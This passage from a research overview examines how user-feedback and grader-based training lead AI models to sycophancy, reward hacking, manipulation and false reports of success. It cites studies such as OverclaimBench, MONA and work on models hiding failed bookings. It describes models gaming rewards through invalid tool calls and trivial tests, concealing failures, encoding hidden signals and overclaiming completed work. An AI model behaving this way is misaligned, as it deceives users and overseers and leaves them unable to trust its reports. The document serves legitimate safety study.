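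With a weight of 0.2, the correction is still ahead by 0.08. Raising the weight to 0.3, without changing the main reward, puts the agreeable reply ahead by 0.03, and training then magnifies that small preference.

OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. It is therefore reasonable to treat the thumbs data as a likely contributor but not the proven cause.

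The checks before release failed for a related reason. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. Thumbs-up clicks were part of both the training reward and the trial with users, so a bias in the clicks could affect both.

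After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch. It also planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. By August, it reported in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback, but did not explain how.

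### Current models under repeated pressure

Sycophancy remains common in newer models when a user repeatedly pressures them. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In each conversation, a simulated user sent the model five messages pressing it to endorse a weak claim or give undeserved praise. Even one small unjustified concession counted as a failure. Across 390 conversations, failure rates ranged from 26.2 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

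Of the failures that the judge cited, 94 percent came after the first reply. A high share is expected, because 80 percent would come after the first reply if failures were spread evenly over five replies, and the simulated user was instructed to build up pressure. A test of first replies alone would still miss nearly all of these failures.

A system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first reduced Gemini's failure rate to 7.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4 to 3.1 percent. The models could resist the pressure but often didn't by default. The same prompt made many of them colder. In a separate set of 110 conversations, Gemini failed to acknowledge or respect what the user had shared in 41.8 percent of cases with this prompt, up from 5.5 percent without it. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided this problem, and Gemini's sycophancy rate with that prompt was 24.9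 percent.

The judge never found a model refusing to change its position when the user supplied good evidence. This is encouraging for the debugging example, since an error message is good evidence. However, changing position is easier than telling the user that an earlier reply was wrong.

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison between first replies and later ones, using 1.2 million trials on medical questions with five open-weight models. When the user's first message contained a false claim, the models endorsed it 2.53 percent of the time. When the user made the same claim after the model had already answered correctly, the model gave in 6.99 percent of the time. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed below 1 percent in both cases. Models gave in most often to bare disagreement, at 8.69 percent, compared with 5.67 percent when the user cited several invented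 sources. Ping and colleagues found that the models examined invented evidence more closely once they had already given an answer.

Older models gave in more often, on a harder task. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, whether hotel reviews were genuine. When the user contradicted them, the models abandoned a correct answer in 13 to 27.5 percent of trials. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", they changed 4 to 11 percent of their answers. Jittham reports that contradiction lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points, but the published rates at which answers changed for better or worse imply a drop of about 13 points, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

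A model that drops a correct answer when a user pushes back, as Claude 1.3 did, is falsely admitting failure, and rewarding admissions without checking whether they are true would encourage this. The results also don't show that a longer horizon is necessary, since single-turn rewards can also be applied to replies late in a conversation, and none of the three studies compares models trained with different horizons.

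### What users do with the code

Some user reactions reflect real results more closely than clicks do. Cursor, an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, partly on how people respond to its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from its interactions with users, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model. If the new version passes a set of tests, it replaces the old one. Because the cycle is short, the model trains entirely or almost entirely on conversations it produced itself. REFUEL is designed to provide the same benefit with simulated users.

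In a live comparison, this training increased the rate at which Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the user's code by 2.28 percent. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and response times by 10.3 percent. An edit that survives is better evidence than a heart reaction, because the user may have run the code by then. But an edit can also survive because nobody has noticed a bug in it, and Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which leaves little time to find one.

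Cursor found two ways Composer earned reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

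The second was harder to recognise as a problem, because Composer learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Suppose, with invented values, that a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. If an edit has probability $p$ of being good, its expected reward is

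$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

Asking a question therefore has a higher expected reward whenever $p$ is below 50 percent. If the answer doesn't raise $p$, the same is true of asking again, and the model may never attempt the edit. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward to stop the decline.

Rewarding restraint could teach a model to avoid penalties instead of helping the user. The clarifying questions in CollabLLM led to better results even though they looked unhelpful, but Composer's careful-looking questions could be a way to avoid a penalty. A model could learn to say "This approach isn't working" for the same reason.

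Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before a user responds. Its researchers predict that feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

### Use, satisfaction and benefit

OpenAI's promise to reward long-term satisfaction does not settle what a company should measure, and the measures it has mentioned can conflict. In its August statement, OpenAI mentions whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, but also whether they leave having done what they came to do. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked.

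Continued use includes time spent and return visits. Stated satisfaction is what people report, whether through a heart, a rating or a survey. A checked benefit is evidence, independent of the user's impression, that the assistant met the need, such as a script that produces the right count. All three are sometimes called long-run success. The log-file example shows how they treat an honest admission:

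| Measure | Reply A: another patch | Reply B: admission and new approach |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant replies in all | 4 | 2 |
| Satisfaction right after the reply | Probably higher | Probably lower |
| Satisfaction once the result is known | Probably lower | Probably higher |
| Chance that the script works | 10% | 60% |

A reward for time spent would favour the doomed patch, since it keeps the user busy for longer. Return visits are harder to predict, because users may come back either because a working script made them trust the assistant or because their script is still broken. Satisfaction depends on when the company asks, as the shoppers' later ratings suggested. Only the checked benefit clearly favours the admission in reply B, because that reply leads to an approach that can work.

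When nothing can solve the user's problem, admitting this again scores no higher than a false promise if only successes are counted. The measure must therefore also include the user's wasted time or, as in the simulated shop, a penalty for acting on false information.

### Changing the user instead of the answer

A longer horizon has another problem, because it gives the assistant time to influence the person whose approval it earns. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the usual Markov decision process to people whose preferences change. If each reply earns the approval that the user feels at the time, training maximises

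$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ is what the system does, and $\theta_t$ is the user's state of mind, including their beliefs and preferences. The system's actions affect $\theta_t$ as well as $s_t$. The system can therefore raise its total reward either by giving users what they want or by making them want something easier to provide.

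In the paper's example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first one scores −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and every later one scores 100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. With any horizon longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist, even though he would have objected at the start.

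In general, suppose that changing someone's preferences has a one-time cost $c$ and then brings an extra reward of $g$ at every later step. Over $H$ steps, the change pays off when

$$(H-1)\,g > c$$

If $c$ is 5 and $g$ is 0.1, this happens once the horizon is longer than 51 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more careful version for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after switching to the second. If the best long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best available without it, then influencing the person is optimal for some long enough horizon.

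The paper doesn't conclude that short horizons are safe. Clickbait, for example, wins attention now but loses trust later, so a longer horizon gives a system an incentive to avoid it. According to the paper, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A longer horizon can make new kinds of influence possible and give them time to increase the reward, but it can also make the reward reflect the harm they do. No choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

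The assistant might also persuade the log-file user that a rough error count from part of the file is good enough. If the user agrees, their later satisfaction will be high, and the script will never need to process all 30 gigabytes. The satisfaction score would be the same whether this was sensible advice or a way to cover up a failure. A checked result is less exposed to this problem, but only if the user's original requirement stays fixed. In the simulated shop, talking a customer out of wanting 8K resolution would not have helped the assistant, because the score still used the original requirement.

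Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, and find problems with all of them. Using only the person's initial preferences can prevent them from legitimately changing their mind. Using their final preferences gives the system the most freedom to manipulate them. A safer rule accepts only policies that every version of the person would prefer to having no system at all, but sometimes the only option it leaves is to do nothing.

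### Learning to hide a failed booking

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested these incentives experimentally in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model held new conversations, the simulated users rated its replies, and the researchers trained it on the best and worst sixteenth of the conversations. They used KTO, which needs only good and bad examples instead of matched pairs.

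| Task | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | 1 | Encouraging harmful habits |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreeing with extreme views |
| Booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | 2 | Hiding a failed booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | 2 | Steering users towards the harmful option |

The booking task directly tests whether the assistant admits failure. The assistant tries to make a booking, but the tool returns an error that the user can't see. If the assistant mentions the error, the user tends to give it a bad rating. During training, the model learned to stop mentioning the error. Sometimes it claimed the booking had gone through. At other times it ignored the failed attempt and asked for more details, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

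The set-up made honesty unusually unrewarding. The tool's error message also contained an instruction not to suggest the booking after an error, so the assistant had less opportunity than in reply B to offer a way forward. A passenger who arrived at the airport without a ticket would rate the assistant very differently, so a longer horizon would probably help here.

The advice task is closer to Carroll and colleagues' theory. A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they try it, they have a good experience and give higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks and push users towards the harmful choice, because this increased its later reward. The researchers acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic, since they arranged for bad choices to feel good.

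A model can learn to exploit users even when few of them are vulnerable. In the therapy-style chats, the researchers made only 2 percent of users gullible and gave the model a description of each user. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in the gullible users and behaved appropriately with the rest. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so average results can miss serious harm to a small group.

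The attempted remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75 percent, with little effect on the harmful behaviour in therapy chats. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. For bookings, the model then stopped claiming success but learned to discourage the user from booking instead. Filtering out false statements can therefore leave an assistant with other ways to avoid admitting a failure.

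All the reported experiments lasted one or two turns, so they don't show that longer horizons make manipulation worse. The researchers tried up to ten turns, but training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. The experiments also didn't involve real users. The theory that long horizons encourage manipulation is sound under its assumptions, but how strong the effect would be in a chat assistant is unknown.

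### MONA and the overseer's foresight

One response is to keep each step's training short-sighted and let an overseer do the planning. This is the idea behind MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train each action on

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Unlike ordinary multi-turn training, this leaves out the rewards that the model actually receives at later steps. The model therefore gains nothing by setting up a trick that pays off afterwards, even if the overseer would never have noticed the trick.

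In the main experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both score 0.95, and the code then scores 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the scores from both steps, so it favours the easy tests, 1.95 to 1.55. MONA compares only the first-step scores, which are equal, so it does not push the model towards easier tests.

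In training, the model using ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write correct but trivial tests and earned a high reward for code that did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned a lower reward but wrote better code, although both methods used the same scores. A chat assistant could similarly persuade the user to accept an easy check, such as running the script on the first hundred lines, and then pass it.

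The overseer's forecasts did not have to be perfect. The researchers added random errors to them in a simple grid game where an agent could block a camera to collect extra reward. Better forecasts led to better behaviour, but even with large errors, the agent performed well without cheating under some settings. This sometimes required the agent to look more than one step ahead.

Random errors are easier to handle, however, than the consistent error that raters make in the debugging example, where they favour whatever looks like progress. If the overseer approves of the doomed patch, MONA will train the assistant to offer it. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method can't fix sycophancy within a single reply, and they don't recommend it for today's systems. They developed it for future systems whose long-term plans people may be unable to follow. MONA removes the incentive to exploit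 later rewards, but it relies on the overseer's foresight, which critics of single-reply scores distrust. It may also miss good strategies that no overseer would have predicted.

One compromise is to base the overseer's approval on a simulation of what happens next. The researchers tried this in a second task, in which a model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide whether to approve them. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning conveyed nationality anyway, by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers scored each summary by the decision that a frozen model made from it, a model trained with MONA also learned to convey nationality through tone. CollabLLM's simulated conversations and hindsight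 feedback also score a reply by its simulated consequences, so they could be exploited in a similar way.

The paper recommends making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately. For the log-file script, one step could include both writing the patch and running it on the full file, so nobody would have to predict the crash.

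## Agents scored on the finished task, and false reports of success

An AI agent can run the log-file patch itself. It edits the script, runs it, reads the error message, tries again, and then writes a report for the user. A developer training the agent can reward only the finished task, regardless of how promising each step looks, for example by having a program compare the script's error count with the correct one. Because this reward depends on the actual result of the whole task, a patch that merely looks right should no longer have an advantage.

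The agent's report is a different matter. If the script still crashes when the agent gives up, a program that checks only the count again scores an honest admission no higher than a false claim. Many tasks also have no such program, and a person or a model has to grade the work with the agent's own account of it at hand. If this grader accepts a false claim of success with probability $f$ and an honest admission earns a reward of $a$, the false claim has the higher expected reward whenever

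$$f > a$$

If admissions earn nothing, even a grader that catches 19 out of 20 false claims will reward them more than admissions.

### Reviews of files the agent never opened

An agent overclaims when it reports work or completion that its own record contradicts, such as saying it read a file it never opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens using OverclaimBench, a benchmark published in September. The paper's definition doesn't require guessing the agent's intentions, and an agent can overclaim even if its conclusions are correct.

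The agents carried out five reviews. One turned a software team's backlog into a planning brief, one checked a set of mathematical proofs, and three looked for problems in code. Nothing blocked the agents, and all the files fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The prompt asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review, so an agent that read selectively could simply say so. The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task, and they ran the eight proprietary models in their makers' own coding tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

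A file counted as read if the agent had seen one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of runs. A model judge compared each agent's report with the list of unread files. In 80.4 percent of the incomplete runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't say it had left files unread. The table shows six of the models. The last three columns are shares of the incomplete runs.

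| Model | Runs that touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
| All twelve | 32.1% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

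Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed more of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files. They missed 58.2 percent, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that touched every file.

Agents that admitted the gap missed 76.8 percent of the defects, even more than the agents that made false claims. This was partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find. The result also shows a problem with scoring only the outcome. A reward for the share of defects found would have averaged 0.42 for the false claims and 0.23 for the honest admissions, which undervalues the admissions because they warned the user to keep looking.

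Getting agents to do more of the work didn't make their reports more honest. In another 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, helpers to which an agent can assign part of a task. Requiring subagents led agents to cover more files, but agents still failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100 percent of incomplete reviews, depending on the model. More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more open about incomplete reviews than less capable ones.

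These percentages don't estimate how often agents overclaim in everyday use. The benchmark has only five scenarios, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made the benchmark harder for Anthropic's models. The central finding is still hard to dismiss, because each agent's own record already contained the evidence that contradicted its report.

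### Model judges and confident closing messages

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested whether a model judge could catch false reports by reading the whole record. The test used 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from the tau2-bench benchmark. In each one, a program had checked whether the agent made the right changes to a database. Advani called a failed conversation a "false success" if the agent's last message claimed to have completed the task, and an "honest failure" if the agent acknowledged that it had not.

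False successes made up 45 to 48 percent of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3 percent in telecom, where the simulated user could independently check the state of the system. Agents may make fewer false claims to users who can check them, but Advani treats this only as a hypothesis because telecom was the only such domain. The share also varied by model, from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for a preview of Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model often explained why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

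Five model judges then read a sample of these conversations. Advani measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The best judge scored 64 percent, and a simple classifier trained on word frequencies scored about 83 percent on tasks it had not seen.

The judges' treatment of honest failures matters more for training. When they compared a false success with an honest failure, they rated the honest failure as more likely to have failed between 70 and 82 percent of the time, even though the agent had failed in both cases. The judges were right to mark the honest failure as incomplete, but they gave the false success credit for sounding complete. A developer who used such a judge for rewards would be setting $f$ well above $a$ in the formula above.

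Confident wording explains part of this. Phrases such as "successfully updated" moved the scores of three judges towards "completed" by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had completed the task. Similarly, crowdworkers found the fewest errors in authoritative text. But deleting the closing message raised the best judge's accuracy only from 58 to 64 percent, and giving the judge the full task specification left its accuracy at about 63 percent. On a second benchmark, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's actions, they did no better than guessing and tended to take longer lists as a sign of success.

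The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and newer models may do better. Advani did not train agents on the judges' scores. The results do show that access to a full transcript is not enough if the judge relies on the agent's description of what happened.

### Failures that are easy to see

An agent that skips a file gets no error message, which might make the omission easy to overlook. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested failures that were visible to the model. They gave six models a user's request and the result of a failed tool call, such as a web page that timed out or a missing attachment, and asked for a reply. People scored all 3,600 replies.

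| Instructions to the model | Falsely claimed success | Invented details | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and claim nothing unsupported | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

Most of the false claims came from prompts in which the user pressured the model. With the first set of instructions, three models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, falsely claimed success 85 percent of the time when the user demanded a definite choice, and often when the user asked them to conceal the failure. The rate was close to zero with neutral requests.

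Those two models misled the user in 83 and 90 percent of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs, where nobody pressured them. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast suggests that a model can report an obvious obstacle honestly and still hide that it stopped early.

The four-part form is a remedy that is easy to apply, and it made the replies more useful. But every task in the benchmark contained a failed tool, so Zhu and colleagues could not tell whether the form would make replies too doubtful about tools that had worked.

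Ordinary chat assistants can also mislead users about things they have not done yet. A user might write "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", and the assistant might answer "I'll remind you" although it cannot act until the user writes again. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 293 such requests. When four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters had no tools and no information about their set-up, 45.9 percent of their replies failed. In most of these failures, the model made a promise it could not keep, and in the rest it claimed to have already done something it hadn't.

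Requests taken from real voice-assistant commands had a failure rate of 26.2 percent. The rate was higher for the requests Tang and colleagues wrote themselves, which made up about half the total. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 4.4 percent of the time and never claimed an action it had not taken, but it was also the judge. The researchers then tried three remedies on the open models. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

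| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduling tool | Needless refusals, with a scheduling tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| State what the assistant can do between messages | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also instruct it to use a tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

A rater who knows which tools the assistant has can recognise an empty promise immediately, so a single-turn reward could penalise it without a longer horizon.

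### Explanations for overselling

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes models that oversell their work, stop early and play down problems. He bases this mostly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims.

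In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something. The model added new versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had converted the program, the model acknowledged that it had not.

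This is one person's experience, and he often gives agents long, difficult tasks with little supervision. He says such problems are probably much rarer in typical coding work and that some may reflect a lack of ability. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports a similar problem. When Trehan and Chopra tried to have models write research papers, the models sometimes declared success despite obvious failures, which the paper lists as one of six recurring problems.

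Greenblatt thinks the main cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. In training, a model that skipped the difficult parts without mentioning it may have received good marks. Finishing early may also have helped if the reward penalised length or long runs risked being cut off.

Some invented numbers show how these incentives could depend on the difficulty of the task. Suppose that doing the work properly succeeds with probability $p$ and costs 0.1 in length penalties. Stopping early and claiming success costs nothing, and the grader accepts the claim 30 percent of the time. The full attempt is worth

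$$p - 0.1$$

On an easy task with $p = 0.9$, this is 0.8, so doing the work is the better option. On a hard task with $p = 0.3$, it is 0.2, and the false claim is better at 0.3. The same grader would therefore encourage honest work on easy tasks and false claims on hard ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents cheat or falsely report success more often on harder tasks. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks. Advani found the reverse pattern in false reports by older coding agents. Among failed attempts that ended with an explicit report, the share reporting success fell from 88.2 percent on the easiest tasks to 70.1 percent on the hardest.

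On another view, the model oversells out of habit. A certain kind of report usually earned reward in training, so the model keeps writing it even when the user clearly doesn't want it. This would explain why Greenblatt found the behaviour so hard to stop by prompting. He told Opus 4.5 to be thorough and required it to confirm that it had completed a checklist before it could exit, but it sometimes falsely confirmed this. If it had been trying to please Greenblatt, it would presumably have finished the work.

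The two accounts overlap, because Greenblatt suspects that most of the behaviour comes from a mix of learned tendencies rather than a single aim. A fixed habit alone also does not easily explain why the models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment became much more honest when their instructions changed. Smyth and colleagues mention other research suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they think a grader rewards. A useful test would give an agent good reason to believe that the grader will compare its report with the record of its actions. An agent pursuing reward should then report more honestly, while one acting from habit would continue to make false reports.

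Smyth and colleagues suggest another possibility, goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. The training tasks may have been short enough that models always did the work they reported. A model that had learned to do the work would then have behaved the same way as one that had learned to say it had done the work, so both would have received the same rewards. The difference would appear only later, when a user asked for a review of many long files.

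Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If graders accepted false claims, developers need to give them better evidence. If models always finished the tasks they claimed to finish during training, they need longer and more tedious training tasks, where they sometimes claim success without finishing. A habit of making false claims might persist after both changes until further training specifically discouraged it. OverclaimBench doesn't show which explanation is right, because it tested finished models and did not vary how they were trained.

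### Rewarding honest admissions in GPT-5

OpenAI has changed its training to address this problem. In the 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, OpenAI writes that its earlier o3 model sometimes claimed to have taken actions or completed tasks when it had not. The card says that reinforcement learning can teach models to trick fallible graders, because attempts that fool the grader earn a high reward. Smyth and colleagues read this as OpenAI's explanation of o3's false claims. The explanation is plausible and comes from the company that trained the model, but the card does not describe an experiment that tests it.

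OpenAI trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 on some tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled a tool, made it return errors, or removed something essential from the request, such as the image the user was asking about.

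This is the most direct attempt so far to reward admissions of failure. The log-file request would suit such training well, because no patch can make the user's design work. The table compares the new model with o3. The first three rows show the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive, and the last shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning version |
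|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Declining unanswerable questions (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks and show by far the largest improvements. The last, from an outside benchmark called AbstentionBench, improved by only 9 percentage points. This suggests that some of the honesty carried over to other situations, but much less than we would expect from the first three rows alone.

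OpenAI also used a model to look for deception in the reasoning behind a representative set of real conversations. The model flagged about 4.8 percent of o3's responses and 2.1 percent of GPT-5's. About one in five of its flags was wrong on an internal test set, and the responses it counted as deceptive included minor cases. The improvement is encouraging, but GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so we can't tell how much the impossible tasks contributed without comparing it to a version trained without them.

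### Impossible tasks and unfinished ones

The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after this change, and they misled the user in 93.6 percent of their incomplete runs. This does not prove that the training failed, because nobody has published OverclaimBench results for o3, the older model, which might have done just as badly or worse. The two tests also count different things. OpenAI gave both models the same blocked tasks and counted responses that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. OverclaimBench covers only runs in which an agent left files unread, and it counts failing to mention those files as misleading. The GPT-5.6 models explicitly claimed a complete review in 48.4 percent of those runs.

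The most important difference is that the models in OverclaimBench could have finished their reviews. They left files unopened, so to report honestly they would have had to say they stopped early. OpenAI describes training models to admit that a task is impossible, which may not teach them to admit that they left a possible task unfinished.

It is also harder to reward this kind of admission without encouraging the agent to give up. Suppose an agent could still finish the task with probability $p$. Ignoring the cost of the extra work, an admission should earn more than a false claim but less than continuing:

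$$f < a < p$$

On an impossible task, $p$ is 0 and continuing honestly earns nothing, so the developer can safely set the reward for an admission anywhere above $f$. On a task the agent could finish, too large a reward would teach it to give up and admit it, as RLAAR's smallest model gave up on solvable problems when too many conversations rewarded abstaining. If the grader accepts 40 percent of false claims and the agent has a 30 percent chance of finishing, no value of $a$ satisfies both conditions.

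Giving the grader better evidence lowers $f$, which makes the choice much easier. Smyth and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's final report with trustworthy evidence from its full record. For file reviews, a program can list the unread files, so a false claim of a complete review should almost never pass. The grader could then give an honest partial report modest credit without making it more rewarding than finishing the job. For the log-file script, the evidence would be the command history, which shows whether the agent ever ran the patch on the full file.

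Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction late in training would be enough, because they think models are under pressure to appear finished throughout post-training. They cite a 2025 study of models that learned to cheat in coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Standard safety training removed the misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not in agent tasks.

### Confessing after the answer

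Another approach leaves the answer alone and trains the model to report on it honestly afterwards. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's work on "confessions", in which a model answers and then writes a separate statement about its own behaviour. The reward for an honest confession does not depend on how well the model did the task. According to the paper, the method rarely missed misbehaviour.

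Separating the two rewards removes the conflict between them. Under a single score, an agent that admits skipping a file can lose credit for a report that would otherwise have passed. With separate scores, the agent keeps whatever credit the report received and can gain more by admitting the omission. Greenblatt's experience suggests this could work, since Opus 4.5 typically acknowledged unfinished work as soon as he asked about it.

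But rewarding the confession separately doesn't make the first answer more honest. An agent could still tell the log-file user that the patch works and then confess that it never ran the script. The confession helps only if the user reads it or a monitoring system acts on it. The developer also needs a way to check confessions, because a judge misled by confident closing messages might also be misled by humble ones, and the model could then learn to write confessions that only sound candid.

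One related method for training honest reports taught models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and they also became more willing to admit to hidden goals in tests designed to draw these out. *Split Personality Training* instead trains a removable set of extra weights to give the honest report, and developers switch these weights off while the model writes its ordinary answer. The training therefore can't make the main model worse at its job or its ordinary answers more honest.

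### Progress by the end of 2026

AI companies now check their own models for false reports of success. Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims and say that Opus 5 can pass on its subagents' claims without checking them. The card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI repeated the deception tests from the GPT-5 card and added two behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. One was asking for unnecessary confirmations, similar to the questions Cursor's Composer model learned to ask to avoid risky edits.

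Newer models appear to behave better overall. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That category includes more than false reports of success, so the drop doesn't show how much the rate of those reports changed.

Public trackers give a wider comparison, but they mainly measure whether agents cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* covers one that the security startup Gray Swan released in December 2026. The tracker records how often a model passes a check without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent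 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Even the lowest rate adds up over many tasks. If an agent has 100 independent opportunities to cheat and takes each with a probability of 0.8 percent, the chance that it cheats at least once is

$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 0.55$$

Results also depend heavily on the test. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety released CheatBench in the autumn. Opus 5.5 did best on it at 11 percent, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 percent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. On Gray Swan's test, the four best models all came from OpenAI.

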